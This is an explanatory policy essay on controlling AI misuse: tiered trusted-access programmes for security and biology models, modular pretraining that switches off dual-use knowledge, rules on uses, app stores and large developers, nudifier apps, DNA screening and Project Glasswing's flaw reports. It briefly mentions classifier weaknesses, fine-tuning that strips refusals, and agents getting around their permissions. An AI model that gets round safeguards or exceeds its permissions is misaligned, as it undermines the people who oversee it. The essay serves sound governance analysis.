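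Anthropic restricts resale by letting members, by default, use the programme only for their own organisation's security. A security firm needs separate approval for each service it offers to clients. In an approved service, the firm's staff operate the model and check the results, and the client never sends a request or sees the raw output. Firms can also apply to build defensive products, but Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers direct the model.

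A firm that serves clients without approval can lose its place in the programme. This is a much weaker penalty than the criminal penalties for selling a controlled drug illegally.

Anthropic limits what approved users can do, just as a prescription is valid only for a legitimate medical purpose. In every tier it prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also prohibits any request in which the user states a malicious intent, but few criminals will do so. The biology safeguards still apply to users approved for security work.

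### OpenAI's tiers for security and biology

OpenAI started with wider access than Anthropic. It launched its programme in February with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), and by April it was adding tiers that gave more access to users who passed stricter checks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's decision to let only about 40 organisations use Mythos. The gap has since narrowed because individuals can now apply for Anthropic's lowest tier.

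OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how its models responded at each level of access in May. When a user asked for a working demonstration of a published flaw, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered to help find vulnerable systems instead. For a verified user, the same model wrote the demonstration and a test server to run it on. When the verified user then asked to try it on a live site, GPT-5.5 declined and suggested checks on systems the organisation owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered only to a small group of defenders, prepared the attack and broke into a test machine.

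The second request included no proof that the user had permission to attack the site. OpenAI relied on its earlier check of the organisation, on monitoring, and on the organisation's promise to stay within the law.

In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for simulated attacks and advanced research. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that, on a set of highly sensitive security requests, the general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent for ordinary users and 2.0 per cent for Blue users, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0 per cent. Blue removes the separate classifiers but not the refusals trained into the model, so it makes almost no difference for requests like these. It helps with ordinary defensive work that the classifiers would otherwise block.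 The figures are evidence that approved users can get their work done, but they do not measure whether the checks keep attackers out.

OpenAI now applies the tiers differently to different models. OpenAI's rules in late November were as follows for some of the main ones:

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
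| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

A Blue user gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol but not from GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI has also become stricter about who can hold the higher tier. In August it said both tiers were available to approved individuals and organisations, but individuals can now apply only for Blue.

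Its other conditions are close to Anthropic's. Members may not resell access, pass it on or build it into products for customers, and approval does not exempt them from data retention. Individuals have had to use hardware security keys since September. An administrator must turn on the extra access for particular staff or projects, and users of OpenAI's coding application must also turn it on themselves before making a request. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) describes a separate partner programme that lets approved security vendors use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in what they sell.

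The newest model, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, came out on 5 November. OpenAI trained it to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the scope researchers set. OpenAI rates its hacking ability as Critical on its own risk scale, above the previous version's High rating. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first because of the danger of misuse. OpenAI plans to extend it to everyone in Daybreak Red.

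Individuals cannot join the biology programme. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says organisations must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have their own rules and controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in secure settings. OpenAI began with businesses in the United States and opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide in September. The closest drug rule covers Schedule I substances, which only federally approved researchers may handle. In the biology programme, however, OpenAI both sells the model and decides which research is legitimate.

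Restricting a specialist model adds only limited protection if an unrestricted model is nearly as good. At launch, GPT-Rosalind had an uneven advantage over GPT-5.4, the OpenAI model anyone could buy. Its best attempts at predicting the function of RNA sequences ranked above 95 per cent of past scores from human experts, but it beat GPT-5.4 on only 6 of 11 tasks in a benchmark of general laboratory research.

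In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI also announces sponsored access to the restricted model for developers of pandemic defences, and wider access for the US government and its allies. One of the first recipients, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, screens orders for synthetic DNA. Another organisation with access, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, works on vaccines. If these projects succeed, they would offer some protection even against people who misuse a different model.

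### Three ways to build a tier

The simplest way to give approved users more capability is to adjust the classifiers around a model that everyone shares. A host can do this for each account, or even each request, and reverse it immediately. The disadvantage is that the model has the full ability whoever is using it, and only the safeguards keep other users from reaching it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* acknowledges that government testers found weaknesses in its classifiers both before and after deployment.

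A second method is to train a more permissive model and offer it only to approved users. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5. Its successor completed many more of the sensitive requests but did worse than the general GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws, apparently because its reports were sometimes too short. A separate model also needs continual replacement, and OpenAI will withdraw GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API in February 2027. GPT-6 Cyber is much better at hacking than its predecessors, so OpenAI is now withholding an ability from most users as well as relaxing refusals for a few.

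Removable modules would go further, since ordinary users would get a model that lacks the ability. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* adds small extra modules to each layer of a language model, one for each dual-use subject. The layer's output is the sum of a core part, which is always on, and whichever modules the host has switched on:

output = core(x) + m<sub>1</sub> × module<sub>1</sub>(x) + m<sub>2</sub> × module<sub>2</sub>(x) + …

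Here x is the layer's input and each m is 1 for a module that is on and 0 for one that is off.

The researchers label the training text by subject. When the model trains on virology text, the shared core and the virology module both process it. Every training step on this text adjusts the module, but only some adjust the core, so most of the specialist knowledge collects in the module. Training on general text always adjusts the core, and the researchers occasionally switch on a randomly chosen module so that the core adapts to working with it. Afterwards, the host can switch off the virology module for the public and leave it on for a verified laboratory.

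In the main experiment, the researchers trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus 160 million tokens on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Data filtering took five separate training runs to produce five versions of the model. The modular method roughly matched all five with one run, at a fifth of the cost. Small add-ons attached after the main training worked about as well as the modules when used one at a time, but they usually interfered with each other when several were on together. The modules didn't have this problem, so four of them could provide 16 different combinations of abilities.

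The researchers measured how much a model had lost by comparing it with an ordinary model at earlier points in training. A score of 0.60 on virology means the model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did after 60 per cent of its training. When they labelled only half the training text, the modular model scored 0.60 on the subjects it was supposed to lack, and the model trained with filtering scored 0.85. They think that once a module has begun to specialise, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled text on its subject. This could be an advantage, because nobody can label a huge collection of text perfectly.

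Still, 0.60 is far from ignorance. Much of what helps a small model predict a virology paper is general knowledge of English and scientific writing, which the core keeps. With full labelling, the loss of the removed subjects grew as models increased from 50 million to 5 billion weights, which is the most encouraging result for using the method on a leading model. But the researchers measured text prediction, not success at dangerous tasks, and did not test whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Subjects that overlap heavily may also be impossible to separate. A developer that wants a good chemistry tutor, for instance, may have to accept some knowledge of poisons in the core.

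### A tier that nobody may enter

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own access rules. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the result as a new centre of power, because the two companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. Shevlane anticipated this objection and replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, much as governments forbid shops from selling alcohol to children.

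*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes three tiers of access for entire AI systems. The lowest tier is for learning. Its systems have deliberately limited abilities, and anyone can use them anonymously or download the weights. The middle tier is for research and development, and requires registration, identity checks and monitoring that become stricter as capability rises. The top tier is for systems at or near the frontier. Only vetted organisations with a legitimate need can use these systems, and developers may not publish the weights. National AI safety institutes or an international standards body would define the tiers and oversee access.

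A regulator would rate each system from 1 to 3 on its capability, its autonomy, the danger of the field it works in, and its intended use and safety record. The highest of the four ratings would be the system's tier. Suppose a tutor for schoolchildren rates 1 for intended use, 1 for field, 2 for capability, and 3 for autonomy because it can act for long periods without supervision. It would go in the top tier, so children could not use it. Its developer would have to remove the autonomy to sell it as a tutor. The access rules would therefore put pressure on developers to limit what their products can do.

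Toh and Jain's proposal is much stricter than current practice. OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Astra to ordinary customers with standard safeguards and verifies only those who want fewer refusals in security work. Toh and Jain would reserve all of a frontier system's abilities for vetted organisations, even writing a letter or explaining a contract. Their approach leaves less for a misuser to gain by getting round a classifier, but it also prevents far more legitimate use.

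The proposal also sets a ceiling on capability above its three tiers. Permitted access narrows as a system becomes more capable and reaches zero at the ceiling. Under the proposal, nobody should build or deploy a system beyond that point, however carefully its users are vetted. The ceiling comes from a companion proposal, which sets it at the point where people can no longer keep effective control of the system. Identity checks cannot help with that danger, because a trustworthy user may lose control of an AI system too. The proposal therefore relies on capability control for the most capable systems, and it also depends on developers keeping the weights of frontier models private.

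Axios reported that OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August after safety tests found critical hacking abilities. Three months later, OpenAI gave approved customers GPT-6 Cyber, which had a Critical rating, so it evidently treats that level as a reason to restrict access, not as a ceiling. Toh and Jain give no figure for their own ceiling, so it is unclear whether a regulator using their framework would have allowed the release.

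## The case for regulating products, sellers and uses

A phishing email may contain nothing harmful in itself. It might tell an employee that a project is overdue and ask them to open an attachment, as many honest emails do. The attachment is the dangerous part, and a criminal who asks an AI model to write the email has no reason to mention it. A developer could therefore train a model to refuse phishing emails only by training it to refuse to write emails in general. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that in most misuse, the danger comes from what someone does with a model's answer, which the model has no information about.

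They say much the same about propaganda, citing research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did. A model that never wrote a false sentence could still summarise news stories for a propagandist, who would then add the misleading context.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences to sit where attackers use a model's output. For example, email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses can catch phishing emails whether a person or a model wrote them. They also favour monitoring by the host, because an analyst who can read hundreds of requests from one account, perhaps after an attack, has much more information than a model judging a single request. They would require anyone who hosts a model, open-weight or not, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

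O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, replied in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He accepted many of their points but not the general rule. He argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and that deciding which suits a given danger takes careful work.

The phishing example mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. If models refused to write emails, legitimate users would lose a lot, and criminals could still write phishing emails themselves.

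Their other main example, instructions for a dangerous pathogen, is less convincing. They argue that the information is already on the internet and that the hard parts are getting materials, growing the organism and spreading it. Most questions along the way are ordinary biology, so to be sure that a model couldn't help, a developer would have to make it refuse all bioengineering. But a developer can make an attack harder without blocking all help. It can filter the most specialised material out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, or train the model to refuse questions about it. The argument also reflects the concerns of 2024, when people worried mainly that a model would find information faster than a search engine. A model that could coach a novice through laboratory work would help with the steps that Narayanan and Kapoor considered hard.

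Narayanan and Kapoor's correction to their essay comes close to conceding this. They had listed sexual images made without consent as an exception that a model should refuse to produce. A reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person in a picture consented, so it can only refuse these images by refusing all nudity. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, but added that many developers reasonably choose to do so, since losing nude pictures matters far less than losing email. By the same reasoning, a developer can refuse detailed questions about a few pathogens without knowing who is asking. Their disagreement with O'Keefe then seems to be more about the harm done by wrongly refusing and wrongly helping, which differs for every kind of misuse, than about what safety is.

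### Rules on use

The best-known political version of this argument comes from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) points out that no single law governs how people build computers, but someone who commits a crime with one is liable, and that governments did not impose legal duties on the protocols underlying the web and email. Perault thinks laws against fraud, unfair trade practices and civil rights violations already cover most harmful uses of AI, and that governments should spend money on training prosecutors to apply them. Rules on development, he argues, would favour large companies, which can afford dozens of lawyers.

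Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups and stands to gain if they face fewer rules. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but Perault's main comparison, with hammers, suits his argument because lawmakers regulate how manufacturers make medicines and cars but not how they make hammers.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2024) quotes, also objects to burdening developers but wants more than prosecution after the fact. He would regulate applications of AI in high-risk areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. A proposal published in IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, in February 2026 would also regulate uses, sorting them into tiers by risk and enforcing the rules at app stores, cloud companies and payment systems.

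Enforcing rules through intermediaries such as cloud companies is attractive because they are few and easy to find, while the seller of a harmful app may be anonymous and abroad. US drug law relies on distributors and pharmacists in a similar way, but a pharmacist can read the label on the bottle, whereas a cloud company may not know what its customer's software does.

In *Responsibility follows control*, the software developer Buytaert (2026) proposes dividing the duties among everyone involved. He once wanted an equivalent of the FDA for software, but now prefers the approach taken to drink-driving. Carmakers certify that their cars meet safety standards, drivers pass a test, and bars need a licence and in many states can be liable for serving a drunk customer who later hurts someone. For AI, he would make developers responsible for testing and release, sites that distribute models for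 showing where the files came from and that they are intact, product builders for what a system is permitted to do, and users for deliberate misuse.

Product builders matter most in his account because they decide whether a model's output becomes an action. A model may write a command that deletes a database, but the command runs only if the product has permission to run it.

Buytaert, who supports open-weight models, would still let a government block a release in rare cases. The government would need clear evidence that the release would make mass-casualty or similar harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model made such harm that much easier, but he expected one to do so eventually.

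### Apps that undress people in photographs

Software that turns an ordinary photograph into a realistic nude tests these ideas well, because a model lacks context such as whether the person pictured consented. Some websites and apps sell only this software. General-purpose tools can do similar things. Around the start of 2026, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was publicly editing images on request to put women and children in bikinis or otherwise undress them.

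Criminal law applies to the person who makes or shares the image. CaraComp's *Deepfake Nudes* (2026), from a company that sells face recognition, reports that 48 of the 50 US states have laws on sexual deepfakes. In England and Wales, the Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offence to share such images, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added offences of creating or requesting them. Police have also made arrests over Grok. According to Techdirt, several people face charges of using it to make child sexual abuse material, and some investigations began with a report from X, the social network on which Grok operates. These cases depended on a company keeping records and passing them on, which an anonymous website is unlikely to do.

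A second set of rules applies to whoever displays the image. The federal Take It Down Act gives covered platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains how to complain to the agency if they don't. The duty also covers deepfakes and copies of the image, according to an FTC notice in the Hays Post (2026). In May the agency sent warning letters to a dozen websites. Removal limits how far an image spreads, but the victim has to find it first, and the app that made it can keep operating.

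App stores could reduce the supply of the tools themselves. Tate (2026), in *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*, reports that in July the city sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps. In October Apple changed its guidelines to ban these apps by name, including those that pose as ordinary photo editors. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, notes that Apple's rules already prohibited them, and that about two weeks after the change WIRED described a network of more than 400 apps that people could use to make sexual deepfakes. Sherman, who works for a group that campaigns against the stores, also cites an estimate that Apple and Google made $3.9 billion from such apps, but the estimate is a poor measure of spending on fake nudes because it includes Grok, a general chatbot.

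Payment companies have come under pressure too. In August 2025 the attorneys general of 47 US states and territories wrote to technology and financial companies asking them to act. Losing card payments would cut a site's income, but many sites give new users a free sample, and one free image may be enough to harm the victim.

Grok's owners could change the product directly. In January 2026, X limited Grok's image editing on the network to paying subscribers, then said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. The disputes continued. Victims have sued xAI, xAI has sued a user, and in November Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, xAI's parent company, over sexualised images on Grok. The small websites each have their own operator, so nobody can change them all at once.

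Minnesota has gone further and banned the technology that produces such images. xAI sued in July to block the law. Mike Masnick, who writes Techdirt, thinks people should shun both the apps and Grok, but he also thinks the law is so broad that it is probably unconstitutional.

The European Union (EU) has a more carefully limited ban. EU law had previously dealt with deepfakes indirectly, through rules on privacy and transparency, as Euronews (2026) explains. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a prohibition to the AI Act that applies from 2 December 2026. Its preamble states that companies may go on developing the technical ability to generate images. They may not put a system on the market in either of two situations:

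- The provider intends the system to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.
- Such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards against them.

Cartoons, consensual images and medical uses remain legal. Using a lawful general tool to make a prohibited image is also illegal, but using a badly protected tool for lawful purposes is not. National authorities and the EU's AI Office can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* reports that on the ban's first day officials asked Google's and Apple's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep these apps off their services.

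On the morning the ban took effect, Mantzarlis and Shultz (2026) found in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. In October these sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU and more than 38 million worldwide. The journalists uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture to ten sites. None rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites still used services from mainstream companies such as Cloudflare and Google.

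This measurement is from the first day, so it can serve as a baseline but can't show whether the ban will work. The picture did not show a real person, so undressing it was not necessarily illegal. Still, the sites' main safeguard seemed to be asking users to confirm that they had consent, while the regulation calls for a service built for such images to collect and demonstrate consent reliably. Mantzarlis and Shultz suggest that regulators will need either a full view of how sites process photographs or legal permission to test the sites with real pictures donated for the purpose.

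At least two of the sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Before the EU adopted the ban, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that studies automated systems, warned that the ban could apply to open-source developers who took reasonable precautions. The regulation takes account of how a company releases its model, and safeguards need only withstand foreseeable evasion that requires no "significant technical modification". It is unclear whether that phrase covers the cheap fine-tuning that can remove a model's refusals. If it does, the developer of an open-weight model may have met its duties even if others use the model for what the law prohibits, and enforcement then depends on finding the sites.

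### General systems and catastrophic harm

An app that makes fake nude images of real people has one main use, which makes it easy to ban. Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, objects that product rules are a poor fit for general-purpose systems. The teaching ability and broad knowledge that make a model a good tutor also make it useful to a criminal, and the two uses are hard to separate. If a court finds a developer liable for helping the criminal, it will not reduce the liability because the model also helped students. Leicht expects groups worried about scams, jobs or pathogens each to win restrictions in their own area, with nobody responsible for weighing the combined downsides.

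The Center for AI Policy's *Broadening AI Regulation Beyond Use Case* (2024) recommended a central regulator, rather than leaving each industry's regulator to handle AI in its own field, because one general model can be misused in all of those fields.

Some product regulation does weigh benefits. The FDA approved Xyrem, a form of GHB, despite the abuse of GHB. But the agency was judging one medicine for a particular group of patients, not thousands of uses together.

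Leicht also argues that autonomous systems make it harder to distinguish users from developers. If someone gives an AI agent vague instructions, or several people share one, it may be hard to say who is responsible for what it does. Buytaert would answer that somebody still chose which tools the agent could reach and which actions needed approval. This works for an agent that stays within its permissions, but is less helpful when an agent gets around them in a way the builder could not reasonably have foreseen.

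Another weakness is that product rules may apply too late. In the usual model of product safety, a company builds something, tests it and then sells it. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, argues that tests don't reliably predict how advanced AI will behave after release, and that it could do serious harm during development. Korzekwa is mainly concerned with systems that act against their makers' intentions. The closest equivalent in human misuse is someone stealing the weights or an employee abusing a model before any product exists. A commentary in Fortune (2026) proposes continuous evaluation in real use instead of a single certification, because nobody can test a model with tools that don't exist yet. That would help with unreliable tests, but not with harm inside the company. Korzekwa accepts that product rules may be useful alongside other measures.

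Liability is less effective at preventing catastrophes because it deters carelessness only to the extent that a company can pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a model creates a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an attack that does $1 trillion of damage, and a safeguard costing $50 million a year would remove the risk. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, so society should want the safeguard. But a developer worth $10 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $10 million a year, and it saves money by going without the safeguard.

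A developer worth a trillion dollars would have a much stronger incentive. But for ordinary harms, liability can be too heavy. Under strict liability a company pays even if it took reasonable care, and Leicht thinks this could stop companies from releasing general systems at all, because they can't predict everything the systems will do. Holding companies liable only when they fail to take reasonable care avoids some of this problem, though courts would first have to decide what care is reasonable.

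### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that rules for the most advanced AI should apply to the large companies that develop it, rather than to models or uses. They think use-based rules can burden AI development more than model-based rules do, because every business that adopts AI has to pay for compliance, and some will decide not to adopt it. They cite the EU's AI Act and several US state bills that followed it.

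Lawmakers who regulate particular models have trouble defining which ones to cover. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and an amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, which beat many leading models at mathematics and coding and almost certainly fell below the threshold. Models like o1-mini also improve when they use more computing power to answer, and a threshold based on training does not count that power.

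Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest setting the threshold by a company's annual spending on AI research or on computing power. They estimate this would cover perhaps five to ten US firms. A regulator could then look at everything such a firm does, including how it protects its technical secrets and whether an employee could sabotage its internal safety systems. US regulators already supervise banks and insurers as whole companies, partly because these companies' products change so quickly.

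This approach deals better with danger before release than product rules do, but it does little about the sites that digitally undress people, whose operators can rent or download what they need. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave narrow tools aside and note that many foreseeable misuses are already illegal. A spending threshold is also a rough guide to danger. A small company that found a much cheaper way to train a capable model would escape it, as o1-mini would probably have escaped California's threshold.

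US lawmakers have moved in this direction. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi describes a 2026 bill that would turn California's and New York's rules for leading developers into federal law. Companies would have to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and report on the risks of models they use internally, and the government would gain an emergency power to shut systems down. A single Commerce Department official would enforce the rules. Zvi mainly objects that the bill would permanently override state rules, so if that official chose not to act, nobody else could.

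## The case for preparing society for capabilities that will spread

Rules for developers, hosts, app stores and large AI companies work only if a regulator can find someone to apply them to. That becomes very difficult once people can run a dangerous capability on a home computer. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that many dangerous capabilities will reach this point, and that governments should use the time before then to build defences.

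Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was responding to a proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang to keep dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models. Toner doesn't reject any of these measures, but doubts they can work indefinitely. The best model costs more to train each year, while the cost of reproducing any fixed level of ability falls quickly. Something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming computer within a couple of years. A regulator can follow the most advanced systems by watching a few large data centres, but to stop novices from getting help with smallpox, it would have to watch more people every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less uranium each year, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of uranium.

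Suppose training a model with a dangerous ability costs $100 million today and the cost falls by two thirds each year. A group with $1 million could afford it in a little over four years. A control that made training ten times as expensive would delay the group by about two more years. The wait could be much shorter if someone else published the weights of a similar model, because the group would not need to train its own.

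Toner calls the gap between the best models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which people know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Developers can lengthen it by keeping new models private for a while, and they can test for dangerous abilities earlier so that preparation starts sooner. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for help with known pathogens, because OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices.

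If this is right, access controls delay the spread of capabilities, and their value depends on how people use the extra time. A one-year delay prevents the attacks that would have happened in that year. It reduces later attacks only if defenders use the year to prepare, for example by replacing vulnerable hospital software or stockpiling protective masks. Otherwise, much the same attacks happen a year later, and honest users have gone a year without the capability. This favours giving verified users access over withholding a model from everyone, at least where defenders can use the model to prepare.

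### Screening DNA orders

Some harms are easier to stop at a physical step than inside a model. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, applied this argument to biological weapons during the Biden administration. It argued that software spreads like knowledge, so keeping biological AI tools from terrorists would mean removing scientific data and free programs from the whole internet. But machines that make DNA are specialised equipment with a supply chain that governments can regulate. The newsletter proposed export controls on these machines, mandatory screening of DNA orders, and identity checks at laboratories that run experiments for remote customers.

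Like Narayanan and Kapoor, the newsletter doubted that the chatbots of the time helped much with biological attacks. It cited an experiment in which chatbots made no significant difference to the plans that test groups produced. But the argument for DNA screening doesn't depend on whether chatbots help, and if AI makes the other steps of an attack easier, controlling the supply of DNA becomes more important.

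Laboratories often order custom DNA from companies that synthesize it. Before filling an order, a company can check the customer's identity and compare the requested sequence with a list of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins. These checks work the same way whether the customer's plan came from a commercial chatbot, a stolen model or a textbook.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national screening policy, 15 months after the deadline in its own executive order. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains the rules. Organisations that receive federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and the machines that print it only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify customers, keep records for at least eight years, and screen every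 order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with software that the government's standards agency has tested. Printing machines in laboratories must refuse any job that such software hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use. A recipient that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027, but it doesn't cover privately funded companies, laboratories or individuals, so they can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. Suppliers with no federally funded customers have little reason to pay for screening, and a later administration could revise the policy. NTI wants Congress to cover every supplier by combining two pending bills, and wants the standards agency to test screening software against AI-designed sequences. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection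 point*, finds support for mandatory screening in both parties and in the industry, but lists congressional gridlock among the obstacles. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives. Hopkins suggests that US rules could spread in practice because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers.

Screening also can't stop an attack that doesn't need ordered DNA. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats screening as one part of a larger programme that includes disease monitoring, tracing an attack to its source and emergency response.

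### Naloxone

The medicine naloxone reverses an opioid overdose if given in time. It works whether the opioid came from a pharmacy, a thief or an illegal laboratory, so it can save people whom supply controls have failed to protect. Handing out naloxone and supplying sterile syringes to prevent infections are both forms of harm reduction, which aims to make drug use less dangerous without necessarily reducing it.

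*Opioid overdose rates and implementation of overdose education and nasal naloxone distribution in Massachusetts* (Walley, Xuan and colleagues, 2013) studied 19 communities in which a state programme trained drug users, their families and others to recognise an overdose and give naloxone. Compared with communities and years without the programme, the rate of fatal opioid overdoses was 27 per cent lower where the programme had enrolled up to 100 people per 100,000 residents, and 46 per cent lower where it had enrolled more. The researchers adjusted for differences between the communities but did not assign the programme at random, so part of the gap may have other causes. Hospital visits for opioid problems did not change significantly, as one would expect if the programme prevented deaths but not overdoses.

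No defence against harms from AI is as general as naloxone, which works against every common opioid. Each software flaw needs its own repair, and most vaccines protect against one disease. Antiviral drugs that work on many viruses, which Toner lists among useful preparations, would come closer.

### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to its restricted Mythos model, is probably the best test so far of whether defenders can use an adaptation buffer. Anthropic warned in a draft announcement, which it accidentally made public, that coming models could exploit flaws "in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described the project as giving defenders "a window of time" before others had similar models.

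Project Glasswing began in April with about 50 organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*, Anthropic added roughly 150 more from 15 countries in June, many of them suppliers of software for power, water and healthcare. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that Anthropic expected rivals to match the model within about six to twelve months.

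Companies that owned the code and employed people to repair it did well. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older model. But outsiders can't count most of the partners' repairs, because companies often fix their own software without announcing it.

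More information is public about open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported flaws to the maintainers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the company's counts in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them in November.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
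|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched doubled, but the number waiting for a patch tripled. Maintainers released about 100 patches a month, while Anthropic sent them nearly 650 reports a month. At that rate, they would need more than three and a half years to clear the existing reports, even if no more arrived. That estimate probably overstates the problem, because some reports were only days old and some of the more than 3,000 that Anthropic sent without an independent check will be false alarms. But the patch count includes patches that users have not yet installed.

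Poireault's Infosecurity Magazine article *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported an even wider gap, with 217 flaws fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. The figures come from Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), the counts of fixes differ because Garrity counted entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while the total of 629 includes every patch Anthropic knows of, whether or not the maintainer replied to the report. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells data about security flaws.

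The trend also depends on which count is used. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 15 new fixes in the ledger between September and November, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings. But Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) put Anthropic's wider count at 421 in September. That count rose by 208 over the same period, so repairs were slow but had not come close to stopping.

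Repairs are limited mainly by the people available to confirm that each flaw is real, write a fix and check that it breaks nothing else. Some maintainers asked Anthropic in May to send reports more slowly. Mistaken reports also waste their time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess the other nine. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way.

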